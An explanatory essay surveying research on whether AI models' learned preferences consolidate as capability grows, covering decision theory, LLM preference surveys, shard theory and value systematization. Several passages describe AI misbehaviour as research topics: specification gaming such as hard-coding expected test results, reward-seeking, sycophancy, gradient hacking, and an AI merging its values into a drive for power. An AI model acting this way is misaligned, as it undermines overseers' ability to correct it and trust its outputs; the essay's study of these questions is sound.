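# Whether AI models' learned preferences become more consistent as the models become more capable

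## Learned preferences, consistency and capability: the basic ideas

Training gives an AI model learned preferences, which are tendencies to choose some outcomes or actions over others. For example, a language model that regularly picks a frank reply over a flattering one has a preference for frankness, whether or not it has feelings or awareness. Researchers disagree about how learned preferences change as models become more capable, and in particular about whether a model's preferences become more consistent with one another.

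Suppose a model works as a general assistant. When a programmer submits code for review, the model favors honesty over kindness and lists every bug. When a user writes in distress after failing an exam, it favors kindness and doesn't mention that more study would have helped. A more capable successor might have the same two dispositions in sharper form, each guiding its choices in situations like those where training reinforced it. Such preferences are context-bound. The two dispositions might instead merge, through what is called consolidation, into one broader preference that ranks honesty and kindness the same way wherever they conflict.

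Researchers can measure this trade-off. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave language models short stories in which someone has baked a cake or written a poem and asks another person how it turned out. Each story gives the second person's real opinion, from one to five stars, and the language model picks what that person would say from eight phrases. The researchers then fitted a model of polite speech that psychologists had built for people. It scores each phrase by a weighted sum of how much it informs the listener, how pleasant it is to hear, and what it reveals about the speaker's priorities. Instructions to be informative, or to make the listener feel good, shifted the language models' weights in the expected direction, and much further than the same instructions shift people's.

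In the human results, people who try to be both honest and kind call a one-star cake "not amazing". The same weights on honesty and kindness can thus produce a direct answer about a good cake and an evasive one about a bad cake, so a difference in behavior between two situations does not by itself show a difference in preference.

### How training produces preferences

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text, using a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides developing such a system into six stages, two of which matter most here.

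In pretraining, developers feed the network a very large amount of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights when its predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge. As Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, it has no single perspective, because the text comes from communities with very different values.

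Post-training turns the base model into something like an assistant. Developers may train it further on examples of good answers, or train it to take on a particular character, and they commonly use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a procedure scores it, and the training algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

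The score, called the reward, can reflect human judgments of which answer is better or an automatic check, such as whether a program works or a sum is right. In the example above, honesty about code might come mostly from automatic checks and gentleness with a distressed user mostly from human raters, so the two dispositions could have separate origins in the same network. When training ends, the model stops receiving rewards and keeps only the resulting weights.

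### Preference and utility

Decision theory provides terms for describing what those weights do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring A to B as considering A more desirable or more worthy of choice. Most philosophers treat this as a judgment that explains choices, while a tradition popular among economists identifies preference with the pattern of choices itself. Research on language models is closer to the economists' view. Much of it studies elicited preferences, which researchers infer from a model's answers to questions rather than from its behavior in tasks. For example, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues describe two states of the world, ask the model which it would prefer, and tell it to respond with only "A" or "B".

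Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If preferences are judgments about which option is better, they can be incomplete. For example, someone may have no answer to whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. But if preferences are simply choices, and the agent has to choose, completeness holds automatically. A model that must answer "A" or "B" will pick one, whether or not anything in it amounts to a ranking of the options.

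Transitivity is a more demanding condition. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Imagine a model that buys cars on a user's behalf and currently holds car A. It prefers B to A because B is faster, C to B because C is safer, and A to C because A is better looking. A dealer charges $100 for each exchange. The model swaps A for B, B for C, and C for A. It has spent $300 to end up with the car it started with, though it preferred what it got at every step. Philosophers call this a money pump, and many take it to show that cyclic preferences are irrational. The example also shows how context-bound preferences could appear as a cycle in a survey, if the model judges each pair of options by a different feature.

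A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. No such function fits the car buyer, because it would need u(B) > u(A), u(C) > u(B) and u(A) > u(C), which together make u(A) greater than itself. For a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive.

The philosopher Larry Temkin, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, is among those who see no reason to require transitivity when the most salient feature changes from pair to pair. John Broome replies that the value of a fully described option cannot depend on what it is compared with, and that if the context does change the option, the description should include the change. By this reasoning, the opening example's frank remark to a programmer and frank remark to someone in distress may be different options, which one consistent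 ranking could place far apart. But if options can be redescribed without limit, any behavior can be made consistent, so a useful test has to fix in advance which differences between situations count.

An ordinary utility function records order and nothing else. To learn how much better one option is than another, researchers bring in gambles. Suppose a traveler ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. Then Bangkok is worth 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. The calculation assumes the expected-utility property, that a gamble L is worth the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes:

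U(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent's preferences over gambles fit this formula if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy two further conditions, continuity and independence. Continuity means that for any three ranked outcomes, the agent considers some gamble between the best and the worst exactly as good as the middle one. Independence means that the agent ignores whatever two gambles have in common when comparing them.

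People often break independence. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many prefer a certain $2,400 to a draw in which 33 tickets in 100 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If those 66 tickets pay nothing in both options, many switch to the chance at $2,500. No weighted average of utilities allows both choices, because the 66 tickets add the same amount to each option. An agent can therefore rank guaranteed outcomes in perfect order and still lack the expected-utility property, which is one reason to report ranking consistency and the expected-utility property separately.

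### Four kinds of consistency

Coherence, in this literature, means agreement among a system's preferences, and studies differ in which agreement they measure.

Consistency across pairs of options covers transitivity and the expected-utility property. A model could fully satisfy both within each context and still have preferences that depend on context, ranking options one way when reviewing code and another way when comforting users.

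Consistency across wordings and settings is closer to what consolidation means, but a model's preferences can be more stable across wordings than across settings. Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to compare countries on points such as culture and life expectancy, either directly or as part of a task such as writing a news article, a Reddit post or a video script. For one of the models, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, they also varied the phrasing and the temperature, a parameter that controls how random a model's output is. Changing the task significantly altered the country ranking in 37% of comparisons, and rephrasing did so in 10%. Changing the temperature did so in 5%, about the rate expected by chance at the usual significance threshold. Testing only paraphrases would have missed most of the variation.

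*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reviews studies of value conflicts and concludes that models express structured priorities, but that these priorities depend on how researchers elicit them, for instance on whether the answer is multiple choice or open-ended.

Consistency across repeated attempts, or repeatability, means that a model gives the same answer each time a researcher sends the same prompt. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so Mazeika and colleagues record the probability that a model chooses one option over another, and they swap the order of the two options. Repeatability is easy to confuse with transitivity, but a model that gave the car buyer's three answers every time would be perfectly repeatable and still have cyclic preferences. A model that answered by coin flip would produce a cycle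 in a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. Random answers can therefore look like conflicting preferences, and a model whose answers become less random can appear to have resolved a conflict.

A preference may or may not persist through training. Murthy and colleagues followed two small open models through eight post-training runs that used different feedback data and algorithms. The weights on honesty and kindness shifted most in the first quarter of training, and differences between the two starting models lasted through the rest. Persistence doesn't show that preferences are merging, because merging requires at least some earlier preferences to change, and a preference tied to one context can survive every later stage unchanged.

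### Four ways to be more capable

"More capable" is as ambiguous as "more consistent". A developer can make a model more capable by giving it more parameters, pretraining it on more data with more computation, continuing post-training for longer, or letting it write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, at greater length before it answers. According to Bengio and colleagues, earlier progress came largely from bigger models and more pretraining, while gains since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computation when the model is run.

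These routes could affect preferences differently. Extra reasoning does not change the weights, so the model keeps the same dispositions but has more opportunity to apply several of them to one choice. Post-training changes the dispositions themselves. A larger network may have room for simpler general rules, or for more exceptions. In practice, the routes are also combined. Developers train reasoning models specifically to reason, and a small model can acquire much of a large one's skill by training on its outputs, so a high test score is not enough to identify which route produced it.

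The politeness experiments show how hard it is to separate the bundled changes. On a scale from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information), models with a low reasoning budget projected a balance about 0.23 higher than models without reasoning. For OpenAI, however, that step also meant replacing ChatGPT-4o with o4-mini, which had different training. Raising the budget from low to medium made no significant difference. When the instructions told models to make the listener feel good, the first step up in reasoning strengthened a pattern that Murthy and colleagues identify with sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Reasoning was associated with more honesty or more flattery depending on the instructions, which is not what one would expect from a single merged ranking.

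There are four kinds of consistency and four ways for models to become more capable, and a trend in one of the sixteen pairings need not hold in another. Larger models give more transitive answers in the surveys by Mazeika and colleagues. In the country comparisons, however, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, changed its rankings between tasks most often (33 of 60 comparisons), and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest, did so least often (15 of 60).

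Some of that gap may be noise, since a shift of a given size is easier to detect in a model that reliably gives the same answer to the same question. When Trhlik and colleagues had the models rank 50 outcomes, such as lives saved and money gained, changing the task moved an outcome by about the same number of places in both models, 2.6 for Claude and 2.7 for Llama. But the rates at which the models traded one outcome against another varied more across tasks for Claude, by a median factor of 3.7, than for Llama, by a factor of 1.7. Five models from four developers are too few to establish a trend, but they are enough to show that consistency across settings can't be inferred from consistency across pairs.

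Two views lead to different predictions about these trends. The reinforcement view, which draws on Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), holds that reward strengthens whatever computations preceded it and does not give the model a goal of maximizing reward, so preferences should stay tied to particular contexts. The consolidation view, which draws on Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023), holds that preferences become simpler, broader and more consistent as a system becomes more capable.

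## The forecast that preferences stay tied to the situations that trained them

The reinforcement view starts from an argument by Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who publishes as TurnTrout. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued against expecting a well-trained agent to want reward. That expectation is natural because textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning how to maximize a numerical reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it earns a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, a person who would choose the brain's reward signal for eating pizza over the pizza itself would be a reward optimizer.

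### What a reward changes

Suppose someone goes out for pizza with friends, and the first bite triggers a reward signal in the brain. The thoughts that led to that bite were probably about seeing friends, how close the pizza shop was, and getting out a wallet. Learning makes those thoughts more likely in similar situations. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, learning would have strengthened that thought too, but the reward signal does not create it.

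Turner applies the same reasoning to a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it drops trash into a can. The presses strengthen the robot's computations for recognizing trash, picking it up and carrying it to the can. When the robot later learns what the button does, those computations still drive its choices, and none of them favors pressing the button. A robot that could foresee the effects of its own training would have a reason not to press the button, because doing so would gradually replace its disposition to clear up trash with one to press buttons.

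Policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that the essay mainly addresses, fit this description. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, changes the network after an action by the rule

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is the situation, a is the action the model took, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the model takes a in s. R is the reward, and α is the learning rate, which controls the size of the weight update. The gradient, ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s), is the direction of change in the weights that most quickly raises the probability of that action in that situation. R only scales the update, or reverses it when negative. A positive reward makes the action more likely in that situation whether the model took it to obtain reward, to finish the task or out of habit.

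For example, suppose the assistant that can be frank or gentle is frank with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where the score z equals one weight, w₁, in code review and another, w₂, with a distressed user. Both weights start at 0, so the probability of frankness is 50% in each situation. With α and R set to 1, a reward for a frank code review gives w₁ a gradient of 1 minus the current probability, or 0.5. This raises w₁ to 0.5 and the probability of frankness in code review to 62%. The gradient for w₂ is zero because w₂ played no part in the choice, so the probability of frankness with distressed users stays at 50%.

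Real networks use many of the same weights in both contexts. We can represent this by adding a shared weight b, so that z is b + w₁ in code review and b + w₂ with a distressed user. The same reward now raises b and w₁ by 0.5 each. Frankness rises to 73% in code review and to 62% with distressed users, even though nobody rewarded it with those users. How frankness with distressed users changes after that depends on the second reward.

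| Rewards so far | Frank in code review | Frank with a distressed user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Frank code review, no shared weight | 62% | 50% |
| Frank code review, shared weight | 73% | 62% |
| The same, then a gentle reply to a distressed user | 59% | 32% |
| The same, then a frank reply to a distressed user | 80% | 78% |

If training keeps rewarding frankness in one context and gentleness in the other equally often, the updates to the shared weight b roughly cancel. The separate weights w₁ and w₂ then mostly determine the behavior, and the model ends up almost always frank in one context and almost never in the other. If training rewards frankness in both contexts, every reward moves b in the same direction, while w₁ and w₂ each change only with rewards in their own context. The same update rule can therefore produce two context-bound preferences or one broad one.

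How far an update spreads depends on how much the gradients for two situations overlap. In the example, the overlap starts at zero without the shared weight and at half its maximum with it. In a large network, the overlap depends on the concepts the network already has. Turner gives the case of someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear. The easiest lesson to learn may be to run from large furry animals in general. On AXRP, an AI safety podcast, the researcher Quintin Pope described a network that had learned to tell points inside a circle from points outside it. Correcting its answer for one point near the edge tended to change the circle's radius instead of making an exception for that point.

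### From reinforcement to context-bound preferences

Turner's argument concerns one broad goal, the pursuit of reward. A robot could lack that goal and still have a thoroughly consolidated preference, such as wanting trash cleared away in every situation. The case for context-bound preferences therefore needs a further theory, which Pope and Turner call shard theory. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research center where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of a person whose brain produces reward when a friend smiles. Learning strengthens the thoughts that came just before the reward, such as deciding to visit the friend or telling a joke. Over time these become a shard, an influence on decisions that is active only in certain contexts.

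Reward is linked to context because the computations it strengthens were responses to something in that context. For example, a robot's computation might be "if there is trash in the middle of the camera image, grab it", and training strengthens the response together with its trigger.

Triggers can also be internal. Pope considers a dieter who hides a packet of Oreos. If the dieter had one fixed utility for fitness and another for Oreos, the dieter could weigh the two against each other, and hiding the packet would achieve nothing. Hiding it makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates a preference that has little influence while the dieter is planning the week. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, offered a counterexample. Filan is vegan and turns down meat on menus because of an abstract principle, whatever the dish tastes like. Pope called this unusual, and suggested that people also learn a preference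 for symmetry among their beliefs, which leads some of them to apply moral principles consistently. Shard theory would then itself include a pressure toward consolidating preferences, though how strong that pressure is remains an open question.

An agent can plan competently even if its preferences are tied to particular situations. In another essay, Turner describes shards as drawing on the agent's other abilities, including its world model and general planning skill. An agent that wants candy only when it is near a candy shop could still make an elaborate plan to get some.

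Shard theorists also expect some pressure toward consistency. *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview from the research group Team Shard, compares an agent's larger shards to parties negotiating a common policy. The policy has to suit each shard in the contexts where that shard is active, but the negotiation doesn't settle what the policy recommends elsewhere. An assistant that often talks with upset programmers might therefore develop a stable balance of honesty and kindness for those conversations, but not for situations unlike any in its training. If the negotiation were perfect, according to the overview, the result would resemble maximizing a blend of the shards' utility functions.

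Turner went further in a 2022 essay, *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, which describes an AI that trains on chess games, mazes and other tasks that all end near a diamond. The AI acquires several preferences, including ones for looking at nearby diamonds and for owning more of them. Sometimes it stops to look at a diamond and misses a brief chance to obtain 100 others. It could satisfy both preferences better by collecting the 100 first and looking afterward. Once the AI can examine and modify itself, it removes such conflicts and ends up with a single utility function that applies in every situation. Turner presents this as an invented but plausible story, and thinks that an agent devoted to diamonds alone would be very hard to produce. Still, the story is consistent with the consolidation view that a sufficiently reflective AI would merge its preferences.

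Pope used to expect something similar but no longer does, because of the computation it would require. To weight each shard properly, an agent would need to predict every context it will encounter, and the number of possible inputs is exponentially large. A wrong prediction would give the shards the wrong weights. If this is right, an agent would benefit from resolving the conflicts it expects to meet often, but going on to a complete ranking would not be worth it.

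DragonGod's *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023) states the case most strongly. DragonGod calls a system strongly coherent if its decisions approximately maximize the expected value of one fixed utility function over states of the world. The essay argues that people and animals are not strongly coherent, that deep learning is unlikely to produce systems that are, and that strong coherence may be "anti-natural" to general intelligence. Its main evidence is that people value play, friendship and love for their own sake, even though these helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, which suggests that selection for one objective tends to produce many separate values. DragonGod labels all of this low-confidence speculation.

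One commenter on the essay gives a more moderate version, much of which DragonGod accepts. In this version, agents can have goals, keep their preferences from undermining one another, and fix inconsistencies among the things they care about most. They would not turn themselves into utility maximizers in every context, because that would go against preferences they already have. Another commenter objects that such agents could still build strongly coherent successors, as humans might. That would matter a great deal for safety, but it would not show that training merges the preferences of the system being trained.

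Strong coherence is a demanding standard, because a model's preferences could become more transitive, or more stable across wordings, and still be far from a single fixed utility function. DragonGod also asked for demonstrations of systems that grow more coherent as they train longer or get bigger. Researchers now try to supply that kind of evidence with surveys of elicited preferences.

### Forecasts for larger models, longer training and broader curricula

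Pope agreed on AXRP that the theory predicts future machine-learning systems will not optimize for roughly the same thing in every context. Pope added that someone might build a system that did, but it would be useless. The example was a language model that had been trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment and turned every conversation toward a wedding party. When it could not steer the text there, it ended the document and started a new one about a wedding party. Reinforcement learning did give this model one preference for all contexts, apparently because it was rewarded for the same thing in all of them. Pope's forecast therefore depends on developers continuing to reward different behavior in different situations.

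It also does not separate the different ways to make a model more capable. For larger models, the forecast is an inference. A bigger network's preferences could become sharper within contexts without becoming more consistent across them if it uses its extra capacity to learn exceptions. If it uses that capacity to learn general concepts instead, updates that act through those concepts affect more contexts.

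Pope also argues that models will tend to learn broad preferences. Neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little as the inputs change. By that standard, Pope argues, "always be honest" is simpler than being honest only when a person would notice a lie. Filan replied that which rule looks simpler depends on how one describes the alternatives. If Pope is right, models should also tend to learn a single rule about honesty rather than one for programmers and another for people in distress, unless no single rule fits the rewards in both contexts.

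*Shard Theory* explicitly forecasts that the more reinforcement an agent receives, the wider the range of stand-ins for reward it comes to value. The frank-or-gentle example suggests a second forecast, though this is again an inference. If the two contexts keep rewarding opposite behavior, further training would make the model's choices in them diverge. Its choices would become more repeatable within each context but less consistent across the two.

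Proponents of the reinforcement view say that broader curricula produce broader preferences. In Turner's diamond story, every task ends at a diamond, so the preference for diamonds becomes active in most situations, while the preference for winning games stays mostly limited to games. A finding that varied training produces some broad preferences would therefore not count against the view. But the view gives no reason to expect that preferences formed under different rewards, such as frankness in one context and gentleness in another, will merge merely because the model has become more capable.

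### Corrections to the argument

A broad curriculum also poses a problem for Turner's original thesis. An agent that solves mazes and writes sonnets uses different skills for each, so training strengthens each skill only some of the time. A thought such as "do whatever earns reward" could help with both tasks and grow stronger every time, much as the shared weight b did. Turner acknowledges this but answers that training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities, so a motive to seek reward is only one possible result. His answer shows that reward-seeking is not inevitable, but anything else that helps across many tasks, such as following instructions or pleasing the user, could be strengthened in the same way. A varied curriculum could therefore leave a model with a few broad preferences even if reward was never among them.

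Training can only strengthen a thought that occurs, or one that a small change to the network would produce. Turner originally wrote as if reward only strengthened existing computations, but he revised the essay in November 2022 because training can also create new ones. He also doubted that an agent would think about reward early in training. He argued that a robot that happened to put trash away in a blue room would be no more likely to think about reward than about blue walls.

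Language models are different because they are trained on text about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner conceded this in a 2025 note. In a follow-up on the models of 2025, Turner withdrew the argument that reward-seeking would arise too late in training to become a main goal. The follow-up gives two further reasons to think reward optimization is more likely than it seemed in 2022. A model might act out the stereotype, learned in pretraining, of an AI that seeks reward, and developers who wanted to produce a reward optimizer could probably do so easily.

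Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a system that pursues reward itself. The prediction fails if a credible published result shows a system that chooses reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and that tries to influence the reward signal. The behavior must have emerged without instructions or examples encouraging it. These conditions exclude specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, for example by writing the expected test results into its code. Turner classes nearly all observed "reward hacking" as specification gaming.

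The conditions are strict enough to exclude a model that cares about reward but pursues it only by gaming specifications. Turner grants that researchers cannot reliably tell why a model took a particular action. Even a model that writes about getting higher reward in its chain of thought may be using the word loosely, repeating a pattern from pretraining, treating reward as a means to something else, or valuing it for its own sake.

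A note from September 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and the widely used PPO. Model-free methods adjust an agent's behavior directly, while model-based methods have the agent predict the results of possible actions and choose among them, so predicted reward can be part of every decision by design. Turner expects similar conclusions to hold for many model-based systems, but not for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximizer. Turner suggests that the deciding factor is probably how much of an agent's computation is search done at the moment of choice.

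Language models post-trained with policy-gradient methods fall within the restriction as worded. However, a model-free algorithm can produce a network that plans, and reasoning models compare options in writing before they answer. By Turner's own criterion, the argument is less certain to apply to models that do more planning or comparing.

### Whether smart agents come to seek reward

The main objection to Turner's thesis also relies on planning ability. Rewards are imperfect, since human raters overlook mistakes and automatic tests miss cases. When doing the intended task doesn't earn the most reward, an agent that does whatever it expects to be rewarded for will outscore one that just does the task. Training favors what scores higher, so a sufficiently smart agent should end up pursuing reward. Its preferences would then be fully consolidated, with honesty, kindness and everything else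 serving as means to reward.

Turner replies that selecting for something does not necessarily produce agents that want it. Evolution selected for reproductive fitness and produced people who mostly care about other things. Training that selects for reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies reward, and just as strongly. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors an agent that seeks red objects as much as one that seeks reward.

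Turner argues that real agents cannot try everything, so they do not meet the conditions of theorems guaranteeing that an algorithm will learn the behavior that earns the most reward. If people met those conditions, anyone who would find a drug rewarding enough would have to cross the world to take it. A reflective agent can also avoid experiences that would change its values, as people do when they refuse a drug because they foresee addiction.

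The red-object reply works when the reward and the goal always coincide, but the objection is about cases where they don't. There, Turner's side can say that an agent may learn a separate trick for each gap between reward and task, such as hard-coding the answers to a certain kind of test, without acquiring any general interest in reward. That is plausible when the gaps are few and familiar. But if there are many gaps and new ones keep appearing, one general rule about earning reward may be easier to learn than a long list of tricks, and it would also apply to gaps the agent has not seen. The dispute therefore depends partly on how varied the flaws in a training process are.

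Human behavior gives mixed evidence about whether intelligent agents come to value reward itself. Turner points out that people usually decline to stimulate their own reward circuits at the expense of other things they value, such as their dogs' welfare. But Turner also thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza over the pizza itself if they could have only one. This is close to the choice a reward optimizer would make, although Turner doubts that pleasure is the same thing as the brain's reward signal. Turner expects intelligent agents to value reward to some degree, as a secondary motive.

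In everyday use, a reward-seeking assistant could be hard to tell apart from one with context-bound preferences. It would be frank in code review and gentle with a distressed user, because those behaviors earned reward in those settings. Telling the two apart requires situations in which pursuing reward and doing the task lead to different choices.

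## The forecast that preferences merge into simpler, broader ones

A model's preferences could merge into a preference for reward above everything else, but the consolidation view does not depend on reward. Its supporters offer three separate reasons to expect merging. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thinks training and reflection both favor simpler values. Thane Ruthenis, who also writes on AI safety, thinks a general planning ability requires an explicit goal and will assemble one from the agent's existing habits. According to an older argument from decision theory, conflicting preferences waste resources, so an agent has its own reason to adopt a single utility function.

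### Simplicity and conservatism

In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes an agent that learns to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares this to general relativity, which kept Newton's mechanics as a special case and gave answers where Newton's theory had none. Ngo thinks utilitarianism does something similar for morality. Utilitarians start from much the same intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximizing welfare. That goal accounts for many of those intuitions and also settles cases they left open.

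A scientific theory has to balance simplicity against fit with the data. For values, Ngo replaces fit with conservatism, which means preserving the agent's existing values and goals. Utilitarians often have to accept conclusions that conflict with their original intuitions, so Ngo thinks utilitarianism appeals mainly to people who care much more about simplicity than about conservatism. Someone who merges many separate worries about damage to nature into a general environmentalism gives up far less of what they already valued.

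In one of Ngo's examples, an AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources merges these values into a desire for power over the world. Suppose the AI learned curiosity in research tasks, where reading widely improved its answers. It learned to seek tools in programming tasks, and to hoard in a simulated business, where spare cash carried it through bad months. It also learned the concept of power from reading a lot of history. In almost every training situation, an AI that wanted power would act as it did under the narrow values, by reading more, getting the tool or keeping the cash. The merger is simpler because one value replaces three, and it also looks conservative because behavior in training barely changes.

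The difference appears in new situations. Curiosity gave the AI no reason to care who wins an election, but a desire for power would. The AI also no longer holds its old values for their own sake, so it would stop reading about beetles once it concluded that beetles had nothing to do with power.

A different broad value, such as being ready for whatever the user asks next, would have led to the same reading, tools and savings, so the rewards in training don't determine which of the two the model learns. Ngo therefore considers the outcome hard to predict and lists both harmless and dangerous mergers. In one harmless example, obedience and human morality might combine into doing what a person would have wanted under ideal conditions.

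Merging can reverse a preference. Ngo imagines someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever it is useful. An assistant that merged honesty and kindness into concern for users' welfare might likewise leave some bugs unmentioned. Ngo is broadly sympathetic to shard theory but thinks its supporters overlook this possibility. In his view, a negotiation among shards could leave some of them with almost no influence.

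### How training could simplify values

Ngo compares the process to grokking, in which a neural network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has stopped improving on its training examples. For example, a network trained to add hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, may see only half of the possible sums, memorize them, and fail on the others. With much more training, it can switch to a general method and get the others right too.

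According to the standard explanation, deep learning favors simple solutions, and one general method is simpler than a long list of answers. Developers often strengthen this bias with weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights slightly at every training step. Training then has to keep restoring any large weights a solution needs, which favors solutions that produce the same answers with smaller weights.

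Context-bound preferences would correspond to the memorized sums, and a broad preference to the general method. But clock addition has one correct rule, which also covers sums left out of training. There may be no single rule behind rewarding both frank code reviews and gentle replies to people in distress. If a simpler value leads to different behavior from what training rewards, the network loses reward by adopting it. The analogy supports merging mainly where a broader preference would lead to the same behavior as the narrow ones.

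Ngo also proposes less direct ways that preferences could become simpler. If developers reward a model for accurately describing its intentions before it acts, the model may come to favor intentions that are quick to explain and justify. A model that meets a new conflict between its goals may reason out a compromise, and later training may build that compromise into its weights. A model could even work out which new value would best unify its current ones so that training would make the change permanent. Ngo considers this last case gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences its own training.

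Other features of training favor conservatism. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so the network's values change slowly by default. Earlier layers can be harder to change than later ones, which would protect any values stored in the earlier layers. Developers may also avoid abrupt shifts, for instance by lowering the learning rate, because a model whose values changed suddenly would be less reliable.

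How simple a value is depends on the concepts an agent already uses to predict the world. "Gain power" is a short instruction only for an agent that understands power, so learning more concepts increases the number of broad values that a model can represent simply. Ngo acknowledges that simple values can require complicated strategies. A utilitarian has only one thing to maximize but must estimate many consequences. The agent as a whole might therefore be no simpler, although it could save effort by storing rules of thumb for common cases.

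Ngo expects further systematization to push the AI past valuing reward and toward caring about outcomes in the world. Getting high reward is a very simple value during training, but it gives no guidance once rewards stop. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has suggested that an AI could care about reward only in episodes that become part of its training data. Ngo replies that this condition has many awkward edge cases, such as episodes in which the model's own actions determine whether developers use them for training.

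### Pressures toward narrower values

The same preference for simplicity can also make values narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose an AI values acquiring resources, and developers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. Wanting money earns as much reward there as wanting resources. If wanting money is also simpler to represent, the broader value may disappear. By the same reasoning, an assistant with a general preference for honesty might end up preferring only to report bugs if developers train it further on code review alone.

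The two processes can work together. If an agent merges all but one of its values, the leftover value accounts for much of the remaining complexity, and dropping it makes the whole set much simpler. So an agent can become more consistent by dropping a preference instead of merging it.

Ngo also expects AIs to systematize their values less than people do. The best human examples of systematizing come from morality, and Ngo warns against generalizing from them, since people rarely feel any need to systematize their tastes in food. The human brain is also much more limited than an artificial network in size and in the amount of data it learns from. An artificial network can therefore match human abilities in most areas with less simplification, and can keep more of its original values. The effect of size is hard to predict, because a larger network has more concepts from which to build broad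 values but less need to build them.

A commenter on Ngo's essay suggested that agents could settle conflicts by adding exceptions. Someone whose two moral rules clash in one situation can decide which takes priority there and keep both rules otherwise. The commenter compared this to chess, where players develop more specific rules as they improve. Another commenter pointed out that chess players have one overriding aim, to win. Their exceptions refine a strategy for winning, so growing expertise in chess is compatible with either context-bound preferences or a single goal.

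### A planner that needs a goal

*Value Formation* (Ruthenis, 2022) gives planning a larger role. Its agent has a model of the world and begins with a collection of heuristics, each of which matches a kind of situation to a suggested action. The agent's environment is too complicated for fixed responses, so training gives it a general ability to plan. The planner needs a description of the world and a target, and it looks for actions that will bring the world as close to the target as possible.

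Ruthenis argues that training would not make reward the planner's target, partly because the agent may have no concept of what produces its reward, just as Stone Age humans had no concept of genes. Handing control to a planner aimed at reward would also discard the practical knowledge in the heuristics, and training proceeds by small improvements, so it would not make a change that makes the agent perform worse. But the heuristics together already earn a fair amount of reward, so whatever they jointly aim at is a workable substitute.

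At first, the heuristics direct the planner. The planner gradually infers what each heuristic is for by tracking when it activates and simulating its response to other situations. Ruthenis gives the example of someone who tenses up at a rustling sound in a forest at night. On reflection, the person concludes that this reaction protects against ambush, and adopts avoiding ambush as a goal. Other habits, such as running from fights that can't be won, suggest a further goal of avoiding death. The person now treats the original reaction as a clue to a broader goal and overrides it when the two conflict, for example by ignoring rustling in a forest known to have no predators.

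Ruthenis calls this value compilation and gives several reasons for an agent to do it. If different heuristics control its planner at different times, the agent works against its own past and future plans. Checking a long list of habits before each decision is slow. Broad goals also help in unfamiliar places, where someone who knows only the customs of one small society would be lost.

Compilation usually leaves the agent with a shorter list of more abstract goals, though not necessarily a single goal. The agent keeps both preferences when they have nothing in common, such as a taste in fruit and an opinion about the Oxford comma. If two preferences compete and no broader goal covers them, the agent weighs them by how strongly each heuristic responds, and sometimes one loses completely.

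The order of events can also affect the outcome. For example, someone might enjoy pictures of spiders and facts about them but be frightened when one is close. In a country with few spiders, this person would form a general liking for them, then revise it to liking them from a distance after moving somewhere with many. Someone who experienced all three reactions together might have settled on a weak and uneasy interest. Ruthenis suggests that a language model with fixed weights may be less sensitive to order, because a mistaken merger would not become a habit and the model could redo it.

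In a long reply under the essay, Turner objected that Ruthenis relied too much on what training would select and too little on how the agent would change. Turner also saw no reason for the heuristics to lose control to the planner. In Turner's view, the planner is itself a set of heuristics, such as checking memory for relevant information or proposing five possible goals and letting the agent's preferences choose among them. People who want ice cream within three hours don't search for the plan most certain to produce it. If they did, they might spend all their money hiring friends to bring some from different shops.

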